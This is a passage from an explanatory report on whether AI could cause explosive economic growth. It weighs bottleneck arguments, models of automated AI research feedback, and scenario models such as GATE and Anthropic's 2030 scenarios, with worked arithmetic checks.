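| Falls from 100% to 99% | 2% |
| Falls from 50% to 49% | 4% |
| Falls from 20% to 19% | 11% |
| Falls from 10% to 9% | 23% |
| Falls from 5% to 4% | 56% |

Erdil and Besiroglu make the same point about the last tasks to be automated. Automating one of a hundred bottleneck tasks hardly helps, but automating one of the last five lets workers move to the other four.

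In Jones and Tonetti's figures, people still do 19% of tasks, and that share falls by about 0.3 percentage points a year. With their elasticity of 0.3, growth of 15% would require machines to take over about 1.8 points a year, or five to six times the recent pace. Growth of 28% would require 3 points a year, which would leave people with no tasks in a little over six years. These figures assume unlimited machine capacity, so actual growth would be lower. Anyone who predicts 15% growth should be able to name the tasks that machines will take over that quickly.

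Bottlenecks may also attract the investment that removes them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve by learning from data. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, capital flows towards the ones with little data, and machines catch up there. Automation then spreads fast enough to outweigh Baumol's cost disease and raise capital's share of income. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model, in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough. Both results support the reply's logic, but neither establishes how fast automation will be in practice.

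There are good reasons to expect some tasks to remain hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti's examples include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. Trammell and Korinek add that new kinds of work keep appearing, so extrapolating from today's list of tasks makes full automation look closer than it is. They don't think new work can delay full automation forever, because people have a limited set of abilities, and machines with all of them could also do any new job.

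Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is about the longest plausible delay between AI's first visible effect on growth and full automation. A long delay could keep growth below their threshold, since even a 10,000-fold rise in output is only 12% a year when spread evenly over 80 years. But an even spread is unlikely if the last few tasks to be automated bring most of the gain.

### Work that stays with people

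People may keep doing some tasks even if machines could do them. Computers have played better chess than any human for years, but people still pay to watch human champions. Laws might require a human judge or doctor, and AI that sometimes invents facts might need a person to check its work. Erdil and Besiroglu treat all of these cases as a share of tasks that AI can't take over.

The table shows how much output rises if everything else becomes free. The figure in brackets is the longest transition over which growth still averages 30% a year.

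| Tasks left to people | Elasticity of 1/3 | Elasticity of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 times (4 years) | 10 times (9 years) |
| 25% | 8 times (8 years) | 100 times (18 years) |
| 10% | 32 times (13 years) | 2,150 times (29 years) |
| 5% | 89 times (17 years) | 21,700 times (38 years) |

Erdil and Besiroglu think that people will insist on human providers for 5–10% of today's tasks, and that 0.7 is a realistic elasticity for consumers. With those numbers, demand for human work wouldn't come close to preventing explosive growth. It could prevent it if people reserved at least a quarter of tasks for humans, the elasticity were about one third, and the transition took much more than eight years. That combination seems less far-fetched if one accepts Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3.

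All the gains in the table are level effects. If the remaining tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. The economy could grow 30% a year for a decade and then more slowly than it does today.

Regulation could have the same effect as a preference for human work, or it could delay AI altogether. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could hold back such a valuable technology for decades. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial lead by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints abroad, and the government gave up the bans. Controls on AI would also get harder to enforce as better software reduces the computing power needed to build it.

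Regulation could prevent explosive growth without stopping AI. If it stretched a 32-fold gain in output over 40 years instead of 13, growth would average 9% a year. Individual countries could also slow adoption at home without a global agreement, even if growth boomed elsewhere. Regulation therefore seems a more serious limit than Erdil and Besiroglu suggest when they call it "unlikely" to block explosive growth.

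### Energy, land and investment

Any physical economy has limits, but they may be too distant to stop growth early. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world uses about a thousandth of the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight, and that buildings and cities cover 1.5 million of about 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Without any gains in efficiency, output could grow 30% a year for about 26 years before it needed all that sunlight, and for 16 years before it filled all the habitable land, including farms and forests. A shortage would have to appear long before these limits to prevent explosive growth.

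Less than 5% of world income currently goes to natural resources. If their share held steady at 5% and nearly all the rest went to machines, Trammell and Korinek's model implies that output would eventually grow 20 times as fast as total factor productivity (TFP), compared with about 1.5 times today. If TFP kept growing 0.9% a year, output would grow 18% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu find that if research were also automated, growth could keep accelerating unless about a third of income went to inputs that the economy can't produce more of.

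The low share of resources may be misleading, however. Trammell and Korinek note that energy is much harder to replace with other inputs in the short run than over decades. Very fast growth would leave firms little time to adjust or to build power stations, grids and mines, so energy could become scarce and expensive despite the enormous supply of sunlight.

That makes investment the tighter constraint. For capital to grow 30% a year when 5% of it wears out annually, yearly investment has to equal 35% of the capital stock. If capital is 2.5 times yearly output, this takes 87.5% of output, leaving only 12.5% for people to consume. China's growth of about 10% would take 37.5% at the same ratio, which is demanding but possible. If new machines need as much capital per unit of output as today's economy does, investing 40% of output gives growth of only 11%.

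Erdil and Besiroglu are more optimistic. They point out that China's economy has grown about 15% in a single year, so 30% would only require doubling that rate, with AI to help. They also find that delays of a few years between paying for equipment and using it would lower growth only slightly. Their argument holds if AI workers are nearly as cheap as their $15,000 estimate, because capital would then produce much more. If most of those workers need expensive robots and new factories, the investment required could prevent explosive growth, even without extreme assumptions.

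Erdil and Besiroglu rate each of nine objections as unlikely or very unlikely to block explosive growth, yet they put the overall chance of it at only about even if AI can do nearly all work. These views are compatible because even if five independent objections each had only a 10% chance of being right, the chance that all five were wrong would be 59%. The actual objections aren't independent, though. A low elasticity of substitution between tasks would make unreliable AI, demand for human work and rules that protect human jobs all more damaging to growth, so someone who agrees with Jones and Tonetti about the elasticity should take all three more seriously.

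## Modelling growth when AI speeds up research

Machines that take over production can speed up growth even if people still do all the research. AI that does research could also speed it up by finding methods that make AI better at research. But new ideas tend to get harder to find as technology advances. Whether progress accelerates or slows depends on which of the last two effects is stronger.

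### Why research gets harder

The growth model in the first section included an equation for research, which economists call an idea production function:

growth rate of A = c × R / A^β

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and β measures diminishing returns to research. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, growth halves each time technology doubles. To keep growth steady, the number of researchers has to double too. For other values of β, it has to rise by a factor of 2^β.

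In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found diminishing returns in farming, medicine and computer chips, among other fields. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density doubled about 20 times over that period, so each doubling required only about 16% more researchers than the one before, which corresponds to a β of about 0.2.

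AI could change the outcome because better technology would directly increase the number of researchers. Suppose AI does all the research in a field, and software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(1−β). Progress speeds up if β is below 1 and slows down if it is above 1.

### The condition for explosive growth

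Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning to partial automation and several kinds of research in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* By "explosive" they mean superexponential growth, whether or not it exceeds 30% a year. Growth is explosive if

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

The symbols have these meanings:

- **fY** is the automated share of the work that goes into producing goods and services.
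- **fS, fH and fA** are the automated shares of software research, hardware research and research on all other technology.
- **βS, βH and βA** measure diminishing returns in those three kinds of research.
- **α** is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is labour's share.

One way to understand the formula is to follow a 1 per cent rise in AI labour, the total amount of work AI systems can do. If AI does a share fS of software research, software research effort rises by fS per cent, and software eventually becomes fS/βS per cent better. The same chips can then do more work, so AI labour rises again. Better hardware has the same effect.

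The other two terms reflect the use of AI in production and in general research, which raises output and so pays for more chips. Dividing by labour's share accounts for the extra investment that better technology brings. If the four effects add up to more than 1%, each round of feedback is larger than the last.

The table uses a labour share of 0.6.

| Where AI does the work | β | Research needed to keep pace after technology doubles | Weight in the condition |
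|---|---|---|---|
| Production | None | None | 1 |
| Software research | 1 | 2 times as much | 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much | 5 |
| Other research | 3.1 | 8.6 times as much | 0.54 |

The weights add up to 7.54, so growth becomes explosive once AI does about 13% of the work everywhere. Automating 17% of both software and hardware research would also be enough, as would automating more than 20% of hardware research alone. Automating all software research and nothing else gives a weighted sum of exactly 1, the border between steady and accelerating growth.

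These thresholds count only work that moves from people to AI. Machines already did 81% of tasks in US private business in 2023, by Jones and Tonetti's count, but that doesn't count toward the thresholds because ordinary machines are already part of capital. The thresholds also depend heavily on hardware, which has two thirds of the total weight. If βH were 0.4 instead of 0.2, AI would have to do 20% of the work everywhere instead of 13%.

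Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. With the weights above, the terms add up to 1.33. The simulated economy reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. The simulation assumes this level of automation and doesn't predict when AI will reach it.

### How long the acceleration could take

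The condition shows whether growth accelerates but not how quickly. Suppose technology grows at a continuous rate g, and each 1% improvement raises that rate by ε per cent. The rate then takes

0.9 / (ε × g)

years to rise tenfold. If g is 3% a year and ε is 0.1, this takes 300 years. An economy could therefore meet the condition for explosive growth without anyone noticing a change for generations.

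AI software improves much faster than the economy grows. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use estimates that better software alone halves the computing needed to train AI to a given level every 4.5 months. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster than it is now within about a year and a half of full automation of AI R&D, assuming that no other bottleneck appears and that returns to research stay at their estimated level.

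Their assumption that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast looks too optimistic. One would normally expect the rate of progress to less than double, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. If it exactly doubled, and β were lower by the same proportion so that the balance between feedback and diminishing returns didn't change, the tenfold acceleration would take about 1.7 years. If the rate rose by only 41%, the acceleration would take about 3.5 years.

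These calculations also treat feedback as continuous, but developers have to build and train a better AI system before it can help with the next one. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) proves in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that progress can't become infinite by any fixed date unless the time for each round of feedback shrinks towards zero fast enough. For example, if the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years, but only finitely many fit if every round takes at least a week.

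Progress could still be extremely fast even if every round took three months. AI might become twice as capable in one round, four times as capable in the next and 16 times as capable in the one after that. Ord expects real progress to diverge from such models before it reaches a singularity, so the six-year simulation is better evidence of a strong acceleration than of what would happen in year six.

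The length of a round also matters for Chan and colleagues' estimate. In their calculation, the third doubling of software quality takes about 2.6 months and the ninth takes two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers might keep up by improving existing models without retraining them, or by making training much more efficient. Chan and colleagues say it's unclear how much these methods could achieve.

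### The estimate for software research

Davidson and colleagues take their value for βS from research on chess engines. Chess is a convenient example because programmers can compare two versions of an engine by having them play thousands of games. It's much harder to agree on what makes a language model better, and testing a new idea can require far more computing power.

A small error in βS matters because full software automation is exactly at the threshold. Automating all software research gives 1.11 if βS is 0.9, so progress accelerates, but 0.91 if βS is 1.1, so progress slows down.

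Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the returns to research in three areas of AI. These returns play the same role as 1/βS, and the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would meet the condition for acceleration. But the 90% intervals are 0.7–2.1, 0.4–2.7 and 1.1–3.2, so two of the three include values too low to meet it.

The estimates may be too high because AI companies were rapidly increasing their computing power at the same time. Some new methods, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, help large models much more than small ones. If progress depended on having more chips to use such methods, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the historical record suggests.

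The estimates could also be too low because most of them leave out improvements made after a model's main training. Counting researchers by who has published papers could cause errors in either direction.

### Whether research runs short of computing power

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers (range 2 million to 200 million) if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as current systems. But researchers also need chips for experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is below 1, a shortage of experiments limits progress no matter how many researchers there are.

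Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on wages, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If companies use much more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages, computing and labour are easy to substitute for each other. This method gives an elasticity of 2.58, high enough for AI researchers to make up for a shortage of chips.

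The answer reverses if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Computing became cheaper, but leading models grew so quickly that a full-scale experiment became more expensive. Accounting for this gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. Better software alone could then produce explosive progress only if ideas got easier to find as technology improved. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could also produce explosive progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

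We can't tell from the data which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also assume, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always uses a third as much computing for research as for training. This implies that the number of full-scale experiments never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

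Better experimental methods could relieve the shortage. If a test on a model a thousandth of the size is equally informative, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. But this is a one-time gain unless AI keeps finding ways to learn from smaller experiments.

Research tasks that AI can't do are another possible bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues find that such tasks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, but there is little evidence on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow research.

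Uneven automation could instead produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training an AI system requires two stages that each use half of the computing. If AI improves the first stage until it needs almost no computing, but can't improve the second, overall efficiency only about doubles. Progress then stalls unless AI learns to improve the second stage too. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) makes a related comparison between an AI agent that improves an algorithm and a robot that helps to pick apples. Progress might be fast while there are easy improvements to find, like low-hanging fruit, and then slow down.

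### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough test based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They ask whether better AI could keep accelerating its own progress if companies stopped adding human researchers and computing power for training. The calculation has three steps:

1. With the same computing power, raising a model's ECI by one point takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient.
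2. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so a 15% improvement takes about 15% more research effort.
3. One more ECI point therefore has to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is a gain of 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have required a ninefold gain overall.

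The fourfold figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues cite another survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, or about 2–4% per ECI point. Even an accurate measure of engineers' productivity would overstate AI's effect on research as a whole, because research also depends on computing power.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, counting improvements at every stage of development. If research effort still tripled each year, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the fourfold productivity gain would exceed it. Another estimate, covering only initial training, is 2.5 times a year for the largest models, which would put the threshold at about 18%.

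As of September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably isn't self-sustaining but is getting stronger. The 9% is an average over more than a year, so a recent rise could be obscured. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists behind the test call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

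Chan and colleagues also think the loop is below the threshold but approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their view isn't independent confirmation, but they add evidence of how quickly AI is taking over research work. Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% in roughly half a year. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

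### From faster AI progress to faster economic growth

Even a self-sustaining loop could leave GDP growth almost unchanged for a while. Suppose AI does 5% of the work in production and the supply of AI labour rises tenfold in a year. With the same labour share and Cobb–Douglas production, output rises about 7% at first and 12% once investment has caught up. Bottlenecks in production would lower both figures. If AI did only software research, the supply of AI labour could rise a millionfold without raising output through production.

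AI might also improve mainly at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to speed up first in software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can quickly check an answer.

Progress in a narrow area could still spread to others. An AI system that is excellent at improving algorithms might discover how to learn a new job from a few examples, and could then be useful almost anywhere. This is probably the best reason not to dismiss an acceleration just because it starts in software.

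Chan and colleagues say that even AI better than people at everything might not speed up technology as a whole very much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. For example, AI might design a vaccine quickly, but once the research is done, companies still have to manufacture and distribute it, and health workers have to give it to each person. Davidson and colleagues' condition gives hardware research the largest weight, but manufacturers also need time to produce a better chip, sometimes in factories they haven't built yet.

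Businesses don't yet expect a rapid change. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% in total over the next three years. They may be underestimating future AI, but their plans affect how quickly their firms adopt it.

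The economic part of the feedback loop can start before GDP growth rises. An AI company that earns more revenue, or persuades investors that it will, can buy more chips even if the rest of the economy grows at its usual rate. But it also needs data centres to house them, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

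## Comparing scenario models of fast growth

To estimate how much growth could accelerate by a given year, such as 2030, economists have to simulate the economy year by year. They choose numbers for how fast AI takes over tasks, how much people invest and how easily workers change jobs, and usually only a few of those choices largely determine the result. Three recent models produce growth rates between 12% and 23% a year, and a reader can trace most of these figures to the assumptions behind them with a few lines of arithmetic.

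### Full automation on a chosen date

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the arrival of AI that can do every task people do. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computing a machine needs for each one. In the model, machines can handle more complex tasks every year. They eventually automate all human work if its complexity has a maximum, but otherwise people always keep some tasks.

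Korinek and Suh take their two timelines for full automation, 20 years and 5 years, from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. They then choose the mix of simple and complex tasks to match, so the model doesn't predict when full automation will happen. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this mix as the main difference between the scenarios.

In the 20-year scenario, the economy ends up growing 18% a year. The 5-year scenario only brings the acceleration forward. The 18% comes from a formula for a fully automated economy:

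growth rate = (a − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2

Here *a* is yearly output per unit of capital, which Korinek and Suh set at 0.5. Each year, people discount the future by 4% and 10% of capital wears out. Dividing by 2 reflects people's reluctance to consume much less now in exchange for more later.

The formula does not depend on how clever AI is or how quickly it arrives. If a is 0.4, the value that Jones and Tonetti's figures imply for the United States, growth is 13%. If capital is worth 3.5 times yearly output, as Anthropic's economists assume, a is about 0.29 and growth is only 7%. Growth of 30% would require a to be 0.74.

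The 18% growth rate also depends on people saving 56% of output. If they saved 25%, the same fully automated economy would grow 2.5% a year (0.25 × 0.5 − 0.10). People would have a strong reason to save more than they do now, because capital would earn 40% a year after depreciation. But 56% is well above the 40% of output that some East Asian countries have invested.

Wages collapse in both scenarios because machines can replace any worker. Korinek and Suh's starting values imply a final wage about 64% below today's. The collapse comes after about three years in the 5-year scenario.

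Another of their scenarios has a burst of automation, perhaps of office work, followed by slow progress on the remaining tasks. Wages collapse at first but start to recover around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough machines to make workers scarce again.

The 18% figure is a middle case that leaves out two extensions of the model. If AI also automates enough research, output in the model becomes infinite within a finite time. But if a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, earns a tenth of income and technology doesn't otherwise improve, growth eventually stops.

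### Computing power as the driver

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes the pace of automation depend on investment. It simulates a loop with three steps:

1. Investment pays for chips, data centres and research into better chips and software. Together these determine "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
2. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how much of each it does.
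3. AI, people and other capital produce output, and part of that output goes back into AI.

An imaginary planner decides how much to invest, aiming for the greatest value of consumption over time.

Potlogea and Ho (*AI and explosive growth redux*, 2025) find that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50–70% of tasks.

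The bottleneck formula used earlier for partial automation helps explain how growth can get so high while humans still do most tasks. With GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks, about 0.6, if AI can do unlimited amounts of 30% of tasks and the displaced workers move to the others, the total amount of work done rises about 2.5-fold, or 20% a year over five years. If the workers don't move, it rises only 1.7-fold, or about 12% a year. GATE itself is much more complicated, but its growth depends in the same way on how fast automation proceeds and where displaced workers go.

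Potlogea and Ho consider GATE's default results far too aggressive, and call its prediction of 23% growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely". GATE therefore has three optional additions that slow growth. With these additions, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and so invest less, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. When all three are switched on, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and still passes 30% around when AI becomes able to do everything.

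The model's investment figures are a more serious problem. By default, the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. That is 50 times the $500 billion that companies planned to spend over several years on OpenAI's Stargate data centre project. Adding the research and uncertainty adjustments lowers the share only to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho offer several possible explanations, such as investors expecting regulation or high taxes, but they admit they can't identify the main one.

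The GATE paper takes the gap between the AI investment in its model and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little. The gap is at least as good a reason to distrust the model's dates, since the modeled investment produces the rapid automation. The paper recommends using GATE only for qualitative lessons. The main one, that growth could accelerate long before AI can do everything, is more credible than the model's forecasts.

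Critics argue that GATE could overestimate growth in some ways and underestimate it in others. It ranks tasks only by how much computing they need, so it does not treat physical work that requires robots separately, and it ignores possible shortages of training data. But it also leaves out technical progress outside AI, which could make growth faster.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

The most detailed of the three models covers only the US economy up to 2030. Korinek, Jones, Sacher, Cotter and McCrory published it through the Anthropic Institute in September 2026. Korinek also co-wrote another of the models, with Suh, and Jones developed much of the theory of weak links, so agreement between these models isn't independent confirmation.

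Anthropic sells AI and benefits if investors and customers expect its products to transform the economy, which is a reason to be careful with the most dramatic scenario. However, the company has published the model's equations and inputs, so readers can check the results.

The economists attach no probabilities to their three scenarios and don't present them as predictions. "Anthropic forecasts 15% growth" is therefore wrong. The model shows what growth would be if five inputs describing AI took certain values. Anthropic gives these values for the start of 2030:

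| Input or result | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | Same as 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | Same as 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
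| **GDP above the path without AI** | Under 1% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| **Growth over the previous year** | About 2% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of work done with AI, which is 1.4% now and reaches 4%, 12% or 30% by 2030, depending on the scenario. To reach 30%, the share has to double about every nine and a half months for three and a half years. In the modest scenario, it doubles every 28 months. The Census Bureau's measure of AI adoption has recently grown at about that pace, though the Bureau counts firms that use AI rather than how much of their work involves it.

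### Where the extra GDP comes from

The first part of the calculation is close to Acemoglu's:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of work done with AI × gain where people use it

The model expresses the last term as a natural logarithm, so 123% becomes 0.80. In the extreme scenario, the formula gives 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.80, or about 14% (the exact result is 13.4%). The gains in the other two scenarios are 0.7% and 3.1%.

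The modest scenario resembles Acemoglu's estimate partly because the economists chose their scenarios to cover the range of published predictions. AI does 4% of work in the modest scenario, compared with 4.6% in Acemoglu's calculation. The substantial scenario is similar in size to Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate. These similarities help readers compare assumptions but don't show which ones are right.

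In every scenario, TFP accounts for less than half of the gain in GDP. Most of the rest comes from extra capital, because firms need computers and other equipment to do the automated work. In the model, each 1% rise in the rental price of capital attracts 3% more of it. The economists reran the extreme scenario with other values, leaving AI's abilities and use unchanged:

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP above the path without AI | Average wage compared with that path |
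|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.3% | 9.2% lower |
| 3% (main version) | 32.4% | 9.7% higher |
| 6% | 37.2% | 18.3% higher |
| Unlimited | 43.3% | 30.1% higher |

This number can double the effect on GDP and determines whether the average worker gains or loses. The economists admit that their value of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They defend it because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two.

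The assumption is still very demanding. Capital starts at 3.5 times yearly output, 5% of it wears out each year, and by 2030 it has to be 56% above its ordinary path. By a rough calculation from these figures, investment would have to average about three quarters of US output from mid-2026, compared with about a quarter without AI. Even the version with a 21% gain needs more than half. Foreign investors could pay for some of the investment, and cheaper chips could reduce the cost, but companies would also need sites, power and construction workers.

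By contrast, the elasticity of substitution between tasks hardly matters here. The economists set it at 0.5, and lowering it to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 would reduce the GDP gain in the extreme scenario by only about two percentage points if workers could change jobs immediately. Weak links matter most when machines do nearly everything or when some tasks become almost free, but in this scenario people still do 70% of today's tasks without AI, and AI roughly doubles productivity in the rest.

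Unemployment lowers output somewhat. In the model, AI affects only cognitive jobs, such as management, sales and office work, and displaced workers often take months to find other work. In the extreme scenario, total unemployment reaches 11.9%. Compared with a path without AI, pay ends up 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs and 33.6% higher in other jobs.

### What 15% means in the extreme scenario

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the website that accompanies the paper, describes growth of 15% a year that doubles the economy every 4.5 years. With annual compounding, however, doubling at that rate takes five years.

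The difference arises because the paper's results table reports growth as the change in the natural logarithm of GDP, which is a continuously compounded rate. The unrounded rate is 15.4%, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.154, or 4.5 years. The equivalent ordinary annual rate is e^0.154 − 1, or 16.6%. The paper's text gives the doubling time for incomes per person as five years, a rough rounding of the same result.

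The 15% rate applies only to the twelve months before 2030. From mid-2026 to the start of 2030, GDP rises 40%, or about 10% a year. The model stops there, so it doesn't show growth continuing at 15%. Part of the acceleration would have to end eventually, because AI can affect only the 62% of work that is cognitive, and its spread can't add to growth once it does all of that work. AI would then have raised the level of GDP but not its long-run growth rate, unless it kept improving at those tasks or other technology advanced faster.

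### What Americans expect of AI

Anthropic also had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents predicted when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, how much people would use it, whether it would work alone, how much time it would save, and how long displaced workers would need to find a different kind of job. They weren't asked to predict economic growth. The economists turned their answers into inputs for the model.

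The median respondent expects AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030 and people to use it for 40% of the work it can do. The model then gives a median GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the gain in the substantial scenario. The answers of the middle half of respondents imply gains between 3% and 19%. These results cover only the 3,259 people who answered every question needed for 2030. The survey randomly assigned some of the others to answer about 2027. The website gives the gain as 10%.

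The GDP estimate depends heavily on how survey answers are converted into model inputs. Each of the eight tasks counts as about 12% of knowledge work, so making a Nobel-level scientific discovery has the same weight as writing routine emails. The task list implies that AI could do 71% of knowledge work by 2030, but when people in cognitive jobs were asked about their own work, their median answer was 27% of their hours. Using that figure would reduce the GDP gain by roughly three fifths, to a little over 3%. The survey is better evidence of how widely opinions differ than of what will happen to GDP.

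### What the scenarios leave out

The model ends in 2030 mainly because it has no robots that could take over physical work. If robots improved quickly, both growth and job losses could be much larger.

AI also has very little effect on research in the model. Research receives a fixed share of GDP, so a richer economy spends more on it, but new ideas don't make AI more capable. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. According to Anthropic's website, this scenario would probably require AI that keeps improving itself. The economists include that possibility only indirectly, by assuming rapid gains in AI's abilities, so they can't use the model to test whether this feedback loop would work.

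Anthropic received comments from 18 economists, including Acemoglu and Cunningham, but didn't ask them to endorse the results. It lists several objections that it hasn't resolved:

- Occupations that use AI heavily might grow instead of shrinking.
- The extreme scenario might be better understood as a thought experiment.
- The modest scenario might understate effects that are already visible in the data.
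- The model leaves out the boost to demand from building data centres.
- It follows broad groups of workers, not individuals, and so gives only a coarse picture of what losing a job costs.
- It may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

This list is Anthropic's own summary, so it may not convey how strongly each reviewer felt. The objections would also change the scenarios in different ways. Unemployment would be lower than in the scenarios if cognitive jobs grow, and growth could be much faster if AI speeds up research. The extreme scenario is too cautious because it leaves out robots and AI's effect on research, but its assumptions about investment and adoption look very optimistic.

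### Why the models differ

The three headline rates describe different situations, even though they look similar. The table uses Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, GATE with all three additions and Anthropic's extreme scenario.

| Assumption or result | Korinek and Suh | GATE | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 18% | 12% | 15.4%, continuously compounded |
| When it applies | Indefinitely, after full automation | When AI has automated 40% of tasks | In the year before 2030, as AI use approaches 30% of work |
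| Pace of automation | Chosen to finish in 20 years | Depends on investment in computing | Chosen for 2030 |
| Work AI can take over | All | All | Cognitive work |
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.5 | About 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Source of capital | People save 56% of output in the long run | A planner puts about 15% of world output into AI in the first year | Supply rises 3% for each 1% rise in the rental price |
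| Workers who lose tasks | Move to other work at once | Never move to other tasks | Search for new jobs, often for months |
| AI's effect on research | None in the main scenarios | Improves chips and AI software | Very small |

The elasticities are almost the same, so disagreement about weak links explains little of the difference between these results. The pace of automation and the supply of capital matter more. All three models assume the economy can build capital at an extraordinary rate.

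### Checking a growth claim

The same checks work for other models that predict 15% growth:

1. Find out whether the rate applies to one year, an average or the long run, and what the model compares GDP with. If the rate g is continuously compounded, e^g − 1 gives the ordinary annual rate.
2. Separate the inputs from the results. A model can't support a date for full automation if somebody chose that date in advance.
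3. Compare the share of work AI does today with the share the scenario needs, and calculate how often it would have to double.
4. Estimate the TFP gain by multiplying the share of total costs affected by the average saving. Extra capital or labour has to supply the rest of the growth.
5. If capital grows as fast as output, multiply growth plus wear by the ratio of capital to yearly output. With 15% growth, 5% wear and a ratio of 2.5, the economy has to invest 50% of its output.
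6. Change the least certain input to another plausible value. If the result moves from 32% to 21%, as in Anthropic's model, quote the range.
7. Compare the model's early results with what has already happened. GATE's $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025 fails this test.

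## Reading forecasts from surveys and financial markets

Scenario models such as Anthropic's don't include the probability of each outcome. Researchers can ask people for those probabilities directly in surveys. Financial markets provide indirect evidence, because investors who expect a boom should pay less for long-term bonds.

### What economists and AI experts expect

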